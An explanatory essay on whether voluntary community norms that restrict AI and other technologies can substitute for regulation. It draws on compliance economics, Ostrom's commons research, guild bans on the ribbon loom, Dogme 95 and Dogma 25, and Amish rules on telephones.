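# Voluntary community norms that restrict AI use, and whether they can replace regulation

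## What community norms are and how to judge them

A voluntary community norm on artificial intelligence is a rule that members of a group use to limit their own use of AI, and hold one another to, without being legally required to. Writers' unions, churches, competitions, scientific conferences and open source software projects have all made such rules. Some ban AI, while others, called disclosure rules, permit it but require people to declare it. Most AI rules are only a few years old, so the long-term evidence comes from older restraints on other technologies, such as guild rules on machines or church rules on the telephone. This evidence matters for policy because governments may have less to regulate if groups can reliably restrain themselves.

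### Who makes the rule and who punishes

A community norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and that they enforce themselves, without state penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms as a group's rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden, which social sanctions and pressure keep in place. Sanctions against rule-breakers range from gossip to expulsion.

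In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a social norm exists only if enough people believe that it applies to a situation and expect enough others to follow it there. Tooth-brushing is a habit rather than a social norm, because people do it whatever their neighbours do. A norm of sharing or telling the truth weakens once people think that everyone else has stopped. Bicchieri uses the term "social norm" only for informal rules. Groups that limit AI mostly write their rules down, but this makes little difference as long as members still enforce them.

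Community norms differ from statutes, contracts and company policies in who punishes a breach. The state punishes breaches of a statute, which binds everyone in the territory. A private contract binds the parties who signed it, and normally only they can sue. Management sets a company's policy for its staff and can dismiss people who ignore it, as when a bank forbids its analysts to paste client data into a chatbot. Members of a community enforce its norms themselves, as when translators in a professional society refuse to use machine translation and shun colleagues who do.

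Community norms differ in how much help they get from the law. Members can enforce a purely social rule only by scolding the offender, gossiping, refusing to deal with them or expelling them. The rules of an Amish church district are close to purely social.

Other groups use contracts and trademarks. People who enter a competition accept its terms and forfeit the prize if they break them. An association of authors can register a certification mark, a trademark that others may use only if their product meets the owner's standard. The association can then sue a publisher who puts the mark on a book without permission. Courts enforce these contracts and trademarks much like any others.

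The strongest backing a norm can have is a privilege from the state, such as the sole right to practise a trade in a town. Many European guilds held such rights, and a weaver expelled from the guild could no longer lawfully sell cloth in that town. If a rule with this backing lasted for centuries, the state's support was much of the reason, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from a group that can enforce its rules only through gossip.

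### When a member complies

The basic condition for compliance comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. For a community norm it is useful to write the member's conscience as a separate term. A member complies when

G < p × S + R

where G is the gain from breaking the rule, p the chance of detection, S the cost of the sanction to that member and R the member's own reluctance to break the rule. If the group often discovers breaches and then does nothing, p has to be the chance of detection followed by a sanction.

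Suppose a short-story competition bars outside help (the numbers here are invented). Before chatbots, cheating meant paying a ghostwriter, and it was worth $100 to a given entrant after the fee. The chance of detection was 20%, because the ghostwriter might talk. Disqualification and embarrassment would be as bad for the entrant as losing $400, and the entrant would need $50 to overcome a bad conscience. AI removes the ghostwriter's fee, which raises the gain from cheating to $200, and removes the accomplice, which lowers the chance of detection to 5%.

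| Situation | Gain (G) | Expected sanction (p × S) | Reluctance (R) | Total deterrent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 | 20% × $400 = $80 | $50 | $130 | Complies |
| Only the gain rises | $200 | 20% × $400 = $80 | $50 | $130 | Cheats |
| Only detection falls | $100 | 5% × $400 = $20 | $50 | $70 | Cheats |
| Both change | $200 | 5% × $400 = $20 | $50 | $70 | Cheats |

Either change alone would lead this entrant to break the norm. To get the entrant to comply again after both changes, the organisers would have to raise the sanction above $3,000, raise the chance of detection above 37.5%, or find a way to make the entrant's reluctance worth more than $180.

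Entrants differ in how reluctant they are to break the norm, so the same arithmetic gives a compliance rate. Suppose their reluctance is spread evenly from $0 to $200. Before AI, everyone whose reluctance exceeds $20 complies, which is 90% of entrants. After AI, only those above $180 comply, which is 10%, even though each entrant is as reluctant as before.

The real numbers are unknown, and people do not usually calculate like this. Bicchieri stresses that much norm-following is automatic, and that people start to deliberate when prompted by temptation or surprise. The condition is therefore a guide to what happens under temptation, which is when AI rules run into trouble. Detection may also matter more than penalties. Becker reported a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of conviction affects offending more than changing the punishment, though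 he added that no prominent theory explained why.

### Where detection and sanctions come from without a state

The best-known study of neighbours who enforce rules without courts is *Order Without Law* (1991) by the legal scholar Robert Ellickson. Its fieldwork first appeared in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986), for which Ellickson interviewed ranchers and other landowners in Shasta County, in rural northern California, about stray cattle. Under county law, owners were liable for any damage their cattle did in "closed range", but generally not for accidental trespass on unfenced land in "open range". Residents mostly ignored this distinction, and nearly all of them believed that owners should keep their animals off other people's land.

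Landowners put up with small losses from trespassing livestock and kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. If someone kept offending, they gossiped first and then threatened the animals. A few shot cattle, which is a crime in California. Next they complained to county officials, then claimed compensation, and sued only as a last resort. In most years nobody in the county filed a private suit over trespassing livestock.

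Ellickson's explanation is that neighbours there dealt with one another on many matters, including water supply, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, and expected to keep doing so for decades. So a bad reputation in one matter hurt a neighbour in all the others.

The method failed on a rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, who had lived in the county for about ten years and did not care what people thought. His neighbours gossiped about him and then reported him to the county cattlemen's association, but neither had any effect. One of them sued and settled for $300 in damages plus $100 in legal fees, which Ellis's insurer paid. In terms of the compliance condition, detection was almost certain but S was close to zero. Law also mattered more than the book's title suggests. County officials could warn owners that continued trouble might lead the elected board to close the range,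 and *Beastly Neighbors*, a law review critique of the book, points out that Ellickson sometimes acknowledges that law affects informal order. Entrants to an open competition, who may never meet again, have far fewer ties to one another than ranchers do.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied a more tempting situation: shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals, where each user gains by taking more and all of them lose if everyone does. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, looked for whatever distinguished the systems that had lasted for generations. The specific rules turned out to differ from place to place, so she described eight more general conditions:

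- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is related to what they contribute.
- Most of the people under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Sanctions start low and rise with the seriousness and context of the offence.
- Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
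- The government does not challenge the group's right to make its own rules.
- In large systems, small units sit within larger ones.

Monitoring and mild first sanctions bear most directly on compliance, and Ostrom had unusually good data on both from the irrigation system of Castellón in Spain, where books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. About 1,000 irrigators each had roughly 25 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those 25,000 opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the true rate would be only about 3%. The risk of being caught deterred theft more than the fines, which were a few pennies at most. Guards patrolled the canals, farmers themselves brought about a third of the cases, and under a rotation system the next farmer in line had a strong reason to watch because he was waiting for the water.

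The low fines puzzled Ostrom, who had studied the police for 15 years and knew the argument that penalties must be heavy when offenders are unlikely to be caught. In a chapter she later wrote for *Property Rights and Land Policies* (edited by Ingram and Hong, 2009), she explained that a first sanction mainly provides information. It shows offenders that people noticed and are still willing to trust them, and it shows everyone else that someone is checking.

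This matters because most members comply only on condition that others do. Ostrom called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she took from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had applied it to taxpayers. Taxpayers choose to pay without direct supervision, but they would stop if they thought that cheats got away with it. In the compliance condition, R therefore depends partly on p. A fall in detection first weakens the expected sanction, and people who feel foolish for obeying may then feel less obliged to comply.

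Widespread rule-breaking does not always destroy a commons. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone broke the rules of the common forest, and almost everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet because they thought the hardship was temporary, the violators tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived.

Ostrom's conditions have held up fairly well. Of 33 later studies reviewed in her 2009 chapter, 24 (73%) gave them moderate or strong support, and one strongly contradicted them. But these studies were of forests, fisheries, pastures and water. A farmer whose turn of water is stolen ends up with a dry field and looks for the culprit, whereas nobody may notice that a peer review was drafted with a chatbot. It is therefore an open question how far the results apply to norms on AI use.

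### Costly demands and the cost of leaving

A group can also raise compliance by choosing its members carefully. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Iannaccone asked why groups with strange prohibitions keep succeeding when people could join easier ones. The paper explains that much of what a congregation offers, such as fellowship or help in trouble, depends on how much the other members put in. Half-hearted members enjoy these benefits but contribute little. A demanding rule, such as wearing odd clothing or giving up a pleasure, drives them away and leaves a more committed group for those who remain. Iannaccone later wrote that strictness removes the "seductive middle-ground" (quoted in the Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, 2008). The model also covers communes, political parties and work groups, so it can apply to a writers' circle that gives up chatbots.

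*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) used records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test whether those that demanded more of their members lasted longer. The results supported only some aspects of the theory behind the test. If the screening argument is right, it complicates any comparison with law. A strict group may have excellent compliance because everyone with low R has left or never joined, and compliance would be much lower if the same rule applied to the whole population.

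Screening works only if people can leave, but a member who quits a group to escape its rules may lose friends, customers, a career, or sometimes a family. Even when those losses would be severe, the rule is voluntary in the sense that the state does not force the member to stay, which makes it different from a statute. An adult who joined knowing the rules has consented more fully than someone who grew up inside the group, or who needs membership to work in a trade. It seems best to treat voluntariness as a matter of degree and to report what members would lose by leaving.

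Exit cost also limits how hard a group can punish, because a member who faces a purely social sanction worse than leaving will leave. If quitting the story competition and its circle costs the entrant $400, the organisers cannot enforce a social sanction equivalent to $3,000. A contract can get past that limit, since a court may award damages against someone who has already left. A state privilege can raise the limit by making exit more costly.

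### Compliance, enforcement and stability

Three measures help judge whether a norm works: compliance, enforcement and stability. Compliance is the share of people bound by the rule who follow it. Enforcement is whether the group finds breaches and then sanctions them. Stability is how long the group keeps the rule without stripping it of substance or giving way to outside supervision. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* similarly judges institutions by whether they endure across generations because members comply with the rules actually in use.

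Only evidence of behaviour counts towards any of the three. An announcement, a list of signatories or a self-attestation (a signed statement that one followed a rule, with no prior check) shows only what people were willing to say. Records of fines, audits, expulsions and withdrawn prizes are better evidence. But a year without punishments may mean that everyone obeyed or that nobody checked, and the Castellón figures are persuasive largely because the guards were clearly watching for violations. If members had no use for AI anyway, their abstention is weak evidence that the rule works.

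Judging a norm's stability requires the same caution, because a rule can remain formally in force long after exceptions have made it ineffective. It stops working as a norm when members no longer expect one another to follow it, which may happen years before anyone repeals it.

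## Craft rules against machines, from European guilds to Dogme 95

In early modern Europe, a guild of master craftsmen could ask the town or ruler that upheld its monopoly to ban a machine that threatened its members. The ribbon loom was illegal somewhere in Europe for most of the period from about 1579 to 1765, often because ribbon makers had asked for a ban. In 1995 the directors of Dogme 95, a Danish film movement, also rejected technology that their competitors used. They renounced artificial lighting, added sound and special effects, but had no legal power over anyone.

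### Who banned the ribbon loom

In the seventeenth century people fastened, hemmed and decorated their clothes with silk ribbon, and demand was enormous. A weaver at an ordinary loom made one ribbon at a time. On a ribbon loom, which the English called an engine loom, one person could make up to sixteen at once, and a boy who had never learned to weave could work some versions. So guild weavers stood to lose both customers and the value of their training.

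The earliest known ban was in Danzig (now Gdańsk). A book printed in Venice in 1636 adds that the council had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned, but the story is second-hand. Many other authorities restricted the loom before governments began to allow it again:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| c. 1579 | Danzig | The council suppressed the loom |
| c. 1620 | Leiden | Magistrates banned it after weavers rioted |
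| 1623 | Dutch Republic | The national assembly restricted its use, and renewed the restriction in 1639 and 1648 |
| 1664 | Spanish Netherlands | The government banned it |
| 1676 | Cologne | The city banned it |
| 1685 | Holy Roman Empire | The emperor banned the sale of ribbons made on it, and renewed the ban in 1719 |
| 1720 | Saxony | The government banned it |
| 1749 | Prussia | The king allowed guild members to use it |
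| 1765 | Saxony | The government lifted its ban |

Before the imperial ban, German ribbon makers and the councils of Augsburg and Cologne got the Count of Hanau to lobby for a ban throughout Germany. Augsburg's ribbon makers also got the imperial ban renewed in 1719, despite considerable opposition from merchants.

Inside a town, such a ban should have been fairly easy to police. A 1776 loom in the Historisches Museum Basel is 2.4 metres wide and 2 metres high, so it would have been hard to hide from neighbours in the same trade. Hamburg's council reportedly had such a loom burned in public. Economic historian Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* lists lawsuits, bribes, hired spies and vigilante action among the ways guilds defended their restrictions.

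The ribbons were easier to hide. When the government of the Spanish Netherlands banned the loom in 1664, it complained that people were secretly importing large quantities of machine-made goods from Vianen and Culemborg, two towns to the north. The Dutch renewed their own restrictions twice in 25 years, which suggests that compliance was poor, although renewals can also be routine.

### Where the loom went

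The Dutch authorities also strictly forbade the export of the loom. Burghartz, in *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, a history of Basel's early capitalism, describes how the ban failed. In 1667 Emanuel Hoffmann, who had been staying with relatives in Amsterdam, smuggled a loom from Haarlem to Basel and persuaded the city council to let him use it. By 1670 the city had 22 of these looms at work.

Basel's guild weavers complained that year because they feared the competition, and feared that the empire would shut out all Basel ribbon because some was machine-made. The council sided with the merchants, partly because they had proposed a new export tax on their own ribbons. In the 1680s, while the empire was banning machine-made ribbon, Basel became its leading supplier of silk ribbon.

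The renewed imperial ban of 1719 caused alarm in Basel, where the board of merchants predicted that several thousand people in the city and surrounding countryside would starve. Diplomacy in Vienna achieved little, but Basel then secured access to the Frankfurt trade fair on what Burghartz describes as comparatively cheap terms. Exporters could afford those terms, even though the ban covered most of the German-speaking lands.

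London's Weavers' Company split over engine looms. Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, reports that wholesalers and richer master weavers introduced the looms, which were up to eight times as productive as hand looms. Small masters and journeymen (trained workers who were not yet masters) fiercely opposed them. In August 1675 weavers rioted for several days and destroyed at least 85 looms belonging to 24 owners, according to a history quoted in Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*. The courts dealt with 201 suspects. A guild whose leading members want a machine is unlikely to punish anyone for using it, which may be why the poorer weavers turned to violence.

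The German bans ended because they were hurting the people they were meant to protect. In his edict of 1749 the king of Prussia said that guild ribbon makers working on ordinary looms could not match the price of Swiss and Dutch ribbon, which was pouring into the country. He allowed them to install the machines. He also threatened to fine anyone who treated a journeyman or apprentice as dishonourable for working on one, so the guild's social sanction evidently still deterred people. Saxony went further in 1765 and paid a premium of 50 thalers for each new loom that could weave 12 to 15 silk ribbons at once.

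This was part of a wider decline in the guilds' power to block machines, which VoxEU's *Unleashing growth* dates to about half a century before the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the 1810s. Governments had begun to rule against guilds that went to court to keep machines out.

Guild restrictions could still hold where the authorities kept backing them. Basel's ribbon manufacturers repeatedly tried to dye their own silk, which the dyers' guild considered its work. The council let some firms dye certain colours, but in 1745 it forbade the manufacturers to dye at all, and this time the rule lasted. The dyers also became more accommodating, and over the following decades they were allowed larger workshops and the manufacturers gained a say in prices. In the compliance condition, the temptation to break guild rules was much the same for the ribbon weavers and the dyers, but the expected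 sanction differed because of the council's support.

### Did guilds block new techniques or spread them?

Economic historians disagree about how typical the ribbon loom case was. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, argues that guilds often opposed innovations that threatened the extra income their members earned from monopoly. They lobbied against new devices, forbade members to use them, and boycotted goods and workers from places that used them. She accepts that guilds sometimes permitted or even pioneered new techniques, but concludes that their net effect on innovation was negative.

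Epstein holds that guilds existed mainly to train people. A master who spent years teaching an apprentice needed assurance that the apprentice would not leave early, and the apprentice needed assurance of being taught, so the guild enforced the contract on both. New techniques spread largely as a side effect. Masters worked close together, partly to check on one another's apprentices, and picked up ideas from their neighbours. Journeymen carried methods from town to town. A guild could also let an inventor profit from a trade secret for a while.

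As evidence, Epstein cites an estimate that labour productivity in high-quality woollen cloth, an industry that guilds controlled, rose by about 240% between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth. Most Dutch guilds were founded during the boom of 1610 to 1670, when Dutch industry was at its most inventive. He also argues that some famous refusals were sensible. For example, makers of fine cloth rejected the early fulling mill, a machine for thickening woollen cloth, because it damaged their fabric, and accepted it once it improved.

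Ogilvie relies more on comparisons between places with strong and weak guilds. German and Austrian guilds made journeymen travel, yet those territories lagged behind England and the Low Countries, where travel was not compulsory. In Normandy, 85% of cotton manufacturing had moved into guild-free enclaves by 1782. Much of the Industrial Revolution's new machinery first appeared in Manchester and Birmingham, which had no guilds. Her later book draws on 17,384 observations of guilds in 23 European societies.

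Epstein and Ogilvie agree that Dutch shipbuilding moved to the rural Zaan district and that innovation slowed, but they disagree on whether the guilds had been helping. Epstein counts shipbuilding among the trades in which guilds led innovation, and says that innovation declined after the move. A review of Ogilvie's book by AIER, an American economics institute, quotes her conclusion that the industry made no major design improvements after about 1630, and that almost all new ships came from the guild-free Zaan while the guild yards turned to repairs.

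Ogilvie's case on the net effect seems stronger. Productivity growth under guilds shows that they were compatible with progress, but not that there would have been less progress without them. Her comparisons address that question but do not settle it because, as she acknowledges, countries with strong guilds also had other problems, such as devastating wars and high taxes. Weak guilds also did not guarantee that a city would accept machines. Ogilvie praises Leiden for limiting its textile guilds, but its magistrates banned the ribbon loom after a riot.

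The two disagree less about machines like the ribbon loom than it first appears. Epstein himself expects craftsmen to welcome techniques that make skill more valuable and to resist those that replace it. Both also think guilds needed political support to enforce their restrictions. Epstein adds that this support was patchy, and that when one guild refused a technique, another was likely to adopt it. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild.

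Ogilvie replies that people would not have bought exemptions from guild rules, or moved away to escape them, if the rules had been ineffective. Evasion pushed trade into a black market, where it was risky and open to extortion. Much of the harm from guild rules therefore fell on people who had no say in them, including customers who paid higher prices and the women whom almost every guild excluded.

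### Dogme 95 and its confessions

The Danish directors Lars von Trier and Thomas Vinterberg took 45 minutes to write their ten rules, according to the Danish Film Institute's *Dogme Revisited*. Vinterberg recalled that they asked themselves what film-makers always use and banned it. They signed the rules on 13 March 1995, and Søren Kragh-Jacobsen and Kristian Levring joined them later. Dogme 95's *Dogma Manifesto* criticizes a "technological storm" that let film-makers hide behind illusions.

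The main technical prohibitions in Dogme 95's *The Vow of Chastity* are:

- Directors must shoot on location, without bringing in props or sets.
- They must not produce sound separately from the images, and may use music only if it is playing where they shoot the scene.
- The camera must be hand-held.
- The film must be in colour, without special lighting.

The Danish Film Institute (2018) also lists special effects, genre films and gratuitous action among the taboos, and says the story had to take place in the here and now.

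At first the four founding directors decided which films earned a numbered Dogme certificate. They later gave up this role, and The Independent's *Dogme is dead! Long live song and dance* reported that a director's sworn statement would be enough. Von Trier said, "Of course they can cheat, but they are essentially cheating themselves." The group had registered 35 films by the time it "set the certificate free", as the Danish Film Institute puts it.

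Even the founders broke the rules. In his confession for *Mifune*, the third Dogme film, Kragh-Jacobsen admitted to hanging a black drape over a window for one take, which broke the rules on both props and lighting (Sony Pictures Classics, *Confession*). He had also moved furniture, brought some of his favourite childhood comics, and helped chase a neighbour's hens across the location. *Mifune* kept its certificate on the grounds that only one of these was a genuine breach and the others were merely moral ones. According to StudioBinder, a film software company, Von Trier later admitted to using a stand-in actor and interfering with light sources on *The Idiots*.

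These confessions are better evidence than a signed vow because they are specific and mildly embarrassing, but they can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, since some violations are hard to detect. Viewers can tell whether a camera is hand-held, but a drape over a window may leave no obvious trace, and a director who didn't confess to using one would probably not have been caught. The confessions were also partly a joke, in keeping with the vow's religious language. Movements in Film's *Dogme 95* quotes the American director Harmony Korine, who made a Dogme film, calling the temptation to sin "a romantic option".

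Directors had little reason to cheat on a large scale, since they took the vow in order to work under its restrictions. Vinterberg's *The Celebration*, the first Dogme film, won the Jury Prize at Cannes in 1998, and the certificate let other directors share in that prestige. The vow also covered only one film at a time, so a director who wanted lights and a soundtrack could easily leave by making the next film without a certificate.

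Dogme's success then made its rules less attractive to its founders. Von Trier said that the more fashionable Dogme became, the more boring it was. Vinterberg felt he had taken the idea as far as he could with *The Celebration*. The founders disliked their manifesto being treated as a brand or a genre, and the movement broke up in 2005, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

The two restraints failed for almost opposite reasons. Guild weavers had a local monopoly and could call on the authorities to punish anyone in town who used the loom, but they could do little about Basel, whose cheap ribbons took their customers. The Dogme rule was equally weak wherever the directors filmed, and it depended on their own enthusiasm. Outside competition did far less damage to it than to the guild rule, since rivals' special effects did not make a Dogme film harder to sell and may even have helped it stand out.

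### Dogma 25 and the internet

May el-Toukhy, Milad Alami, Annika Berg, Isabella Eklöf and Jesper Just, five film-makers working in Scandinavia, revived the idea at Cannes on 17 May 2025. *Danish filmmakers launch updated Dogma 25 manifesto* (Dalton, 2025) names the Danish Film Institute, the broadcaster DR and the film companies Zentropa and Nordisk Film as partners in the launch. The new vow again has ten rules. Directors must write an original script by hand, leave at least half the film without dialogue, and work with no more than ten people behind the camera.

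The third rule bans the internet "in all creative processes". The founders say they want to rely on real people in physical reality (Danish Film Institute, *DOGME 25 Artistic Collective Aims to Set a New Direction*, 2025) and avoid a digital reality "infused with algorithms" (Variety, *Dogma 25 Explodes at Cannes*). Oltermann (2025) reports in *Dogma 2025 film group proclaims 'cultural uprising' against internet* that the ban extends to email and that the group promised five films in a year.

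None of the ten rules mentions AI by name, but the founders clearly had it in mind. In a statement read at Cannes, they said that "artificial visual expressions are gaining traction" and promised to defend the human imprint in film. The internet rule keeps online chatbots and image generators out of the creative work. A director could still run an AI model on an offline laptop, which would follow the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. This would also be harder to detect than Kragh-Jacobsen's drape, which the crew could see.

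## The Amish and the rules of the church district

Amish adults promise at baptism to follow the rules of the church for life, including its rules on cars, electricity, telephones and computers, whereas a Dogme director promised to follow the rules for one film. The Amish are a Protestant group that formed in Switzerland in 1693, and nearly all of them now live in North America. They numbered about 421,200 in June 2026, according to the *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. There are now 3,285 church districts, each a congregation of 20 to 40 households. Each district decides what its members may use, and no national body makes rules for them.

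### How a district decides

The Amish call a district's rules its Ordnung, the German word for "order". Most of these rules are unwritten, and members learn them by living under them. The Young Center's *Regulations* lists the main prohibitions among the Old Order Amish, the traditional mainstream. Members may not own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, draw electricity from public power lines, or attend high school. Other rules vary widely. *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules*, on the website Amish America, describes some churches that prohibit indoor plumbing and others whose members drive tractors much as their neighbours drive cars.

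Members reaffirm the Ordnung twice a year, before the spring and autumn communion services. Two weeks beforehand, they hold a closed Council Meeting to review the rules and discuss members who are not following them. According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, communion cannot go ahead until the congregation is united. The economist James Choy reports in *Religion and the Family* (2016) that all adult members must agree to the rules, but that the bishop has the most influence because he sets the agenda. This roughly meets Ostrom's condition that people under a rule should have a say in changing it.

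When a new device appears, leaders may allow it temporarily before the church decides, or wait to see how it affects another district. They mainly consider how it would affect families and the community. In its summary of a 2007 article by Jameson Wetmore, the website Peaceful Societies quotes a minister who said that members try to find out how inventions "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church". A car fails this test because young people could drive to town for entertainment and spend less time at home.

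The same test can lead the Amish to choose an odd-looking substitute. Many Amish carpentry shops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. Compressed air can power a saw, but as another minister remarked, no Amish person has worked out how to run a television on it. The Amish worry more about inverters, which produce ordinary household current, because that current could also run an adding machine or a television.

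Churches also distinguish between owning a technology and using it. A family that may not own a car can hire a driver for a hospital visit or a long trip. The cost and inconvenience discourage frivolous journeys, according to Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?*

Choy suspects that the rules also serve an economic purpose. Limits on schooling and productive technology reduce what adult children can earn, so the children spend less time working for wages and more time caring for their parents. As evidence, he cites the Hutterites, who have similar beliefs but own property in common. They restrict television, as the Amish do, but drive cars and use computerised farm equipment because higher output benefits the whole colony. The comparison suggests that theology alone does not explain the Amish rules, although two groups can interpret similar beliefs differently for reasons other than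 economics.

### Sanctions and adult baptism

Discipline usually starts with a visit from the deacon or a minister, who asks the member to put the forbidden thing away. A member who agrees may only have to confess, privately for a small matter and before the congregation for a larger one. The next step is temporary shunning, which Choy says lasts two to six weeks. The church may shun someone indefinitely for repeated violations or a refusal to show remorse, but will take that person back after a public confession.

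Members may not eat with a shunned person or accept gifts from them, but may give gifts to them. Districts with similar rules tell one another whom they have shunned, so moving to the next district does not end the shunning. The penalties rise in steps, as in the commons Ostrom studied, but the last one is far heavier than the fines at Castellón.

Shunning depends on friends and relatives, who do not always want to carry it out. Choy quotes a man who had left the Swartzentrubers, an especially traditional group, as saying that his brothers would shun somebody in front of the whole family but not when they were alone. The severity of the sanction therefore depends partly on whether anyone is watching the people who are supposed to impose it.

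The Amish promise to obey the Ordnung at baptism, usually in their late teens or early twenties. Someone who leaves before baptism has broken no vow and should not face formal shunning. The church can therefore say that everyone it disciplines agreed to the rules as an adult.

This consent has limits, because leaving is hard even for someone who has never made the promise. Families and neighbours put considerable pressure on young people to join, and parents may threaten to disinherit them. Some members, especially in stricter groups, "draw back" from those who leave before baptism. A young person who grew up Amish and left school at 14 also has fewer ways to earn a living elsewhere.

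### From the party line to the black-box phone

Telephones spread quickly through Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, around 1900. *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble, 2003) describes how farmers there organised their own lines, some of which ran along fences. Some Amish families joined party lines, on which several households shared a wire and could listen to one another's calls.

The Amish had banned telephones from their homes by 1909, according to Blackwell's synopsis of Umble's book. An Old Order man quoted in Invention & Technology's *Shunning The Telephone* traced the ban to a quarrel over gossip. He said two women were talking on the telephone about a third, who had picked up her own receiver and heard them. The dispute reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them.

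The church lost members when it enforced the rule. Some refused to give up their telephones, and about a fifth of the membership left in a split in 1910. The group that left, later known as the Beachy Amish, attributes the split more to its opposition to shunning. The Old Order Amish kept few written records, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the telephone caused.

The county's Old Order Mennonites, a related group that also travels by horse and buggy, avoided a split over the same issue by compromising. From 1907 their clergy could not have telephones, but other members could. Mennonite groups in Ohio and Indiana suffered a major division.

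The Amish later allowed telephones outside the house, largely because their businesses needed them. Neighbours shared a "community phone" in a barn or in a shanty at the end of a farm lane, as LancasterHistory notes. Some shanties have answering machines, where callers leave messages on a particular person's extension. In St. Mary's County, Maryland, a community of about 1,600 Amish and Old Order Mennonites had at least 12 phone booths but still prohibited home lines and mobile phones, according to The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006).

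A mobile phone is much harder to keep out of the house, since it fits in a pocket and may have internet access. The media scholar Lindsay Ems began a three-year study of Amish communities in Indiana in 2012. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems recalls repeatedly meeting people who owned a mobile phone although their church had a rule against it. One of Ems's closest contacts was a minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account.

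Ems does not see this as hypocrisy or exploiting loopholes, because members discuss their choices with their families and church leaders, and the formal rule is only one part of that conversation. The Amish may well see it the same way. But where members own phones openly and nobody disciplines them, the ban has stopped working as a norm, even if they still reaffirm the Ordnung.

About 100 construction crews left one Amish settlement each day and needed to make calls, but several ministers feared that private text messages would make affairs easier and that smartphones would give people access to pornography. Leaders tried to offer a substitute, the "black-box phone", which is a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network. It runs on power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The whole crew shares the phone and can hear the calls. It cannot send texts or open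 websites, and it is too bulky to carry around. The ministers hoped it would make personal mobile phones unnecessary, but it is unclear how many members gave theirs up.

Much of the Old Order has banned telephones in the house for more than a century, but the limits on access have loosened from a booth down the lane to a phone in the work van. The ban on house telephones was easier to enforce because a landline needs a visible wire and a visitor would notice the telephone. A mobile phone is harder to detect, much as AI use was in the story competition.

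### Does strictness keep people in?

The Amish population was about 6,300 in 1901 and now doubles roughly every 20 years. At least 85% of Amish children join the church as adults, according to the Young Center, and families average five or more children. If a couple has five children and 85% join, that adds 4.25 adult members, slightly more than double the original two. Even if only 60% joined, there would be three. Large families therefore contribute as much to the growth as retention does.

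Choy's study offers the best test of whether stricter churches keep more of their children. He followed 3,611 children aged 8 to 16 in 1988 who lived in the settlement centred on Holmes County, Ohio. By 2010, 14.6% had left the Amish church. He compared Old Order districts with those of two groups that had split from the Old Order, the stricter Andy Weaver (or Dan) group in 1954 and the more lenient New Order in 1958. He adjusted for the child's age and sex, the parents' ages and property, and whether the father farmed.

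| | Andy Weaver | Old Order | New Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning of baptised members who leave | Always, in principle | Depends on the district and the case | None if they join a "Bible-believing church" |
| Technology rules | Strictest | Intermediate | Most lenient |
| Adjusted share of children leaving, compared with Andy Weaver | Baseline | 7.8 points higher | 28.6 points higher |
| Births per woman, 2025 directory | 7.8 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
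| Age structure in 2010 | Growing | Growing | Stationary |

The birth figures come from Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community*, and the age structures come from *Amish Population Pyramids*, by Colyer, Stein and colleagues.

Choy concludes that shunning makes people less likely to leave the church. The groups ranked in the same order for boys and girls, and for the children of farmers and non-farmers, although the Old Order and Andy Weaver groups barely differed among families who owned no property. He also found that children of wealthier parents were less likely to leave the church but no less likely to move away. The church pressures parents to disinherit a child who leaves but does not object to a child who moves, so one would expect this pattern if the threat of disinheritance works. Choy admits that wealth might also help a child afford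 to move, which would hide any deterrent effect.

The 28.6-point gap probably overstates the effect of shunning. Families sorted themselves into these groups in the 1950s, and parents who chose the strictest church may have raised more committed children. Also, someone who finds an Andy Weaver church too strict can join an Old Order one and still count as Amish in Choy's data, but a New Order member who wants fewer rules may have to become a Mennonite, which counts as leaving.

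Choy treats his results as evidence against Iannaccone's argument that costly rules drive out half-hearted members, because he found no type of family in which the strictest church lost the most children. But the rules could have driven those members out when the churches split, long before these children were born.

It is even harder to credit the technology rules themselves, because the group with the strictest shunning also has the strictest limits on technology, and comparing three groups cannot separate the two. Lancaster County would make a useful comparison, since its churches share the Andy Weaver policy on shunning but allow more modern technology. The kind of work men do also matters in some places. The share of children leaving rose in Lancaster as men moved from farming to wage labour, but Greksa (2002) found no such increase in Geauga County, Ohio. Another possible cause is the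 widening gap between Amish life and everyone else's. The sociologist Joseph Donnermeyer told The Washington Times (2012) that this gap had become much harder to cross.

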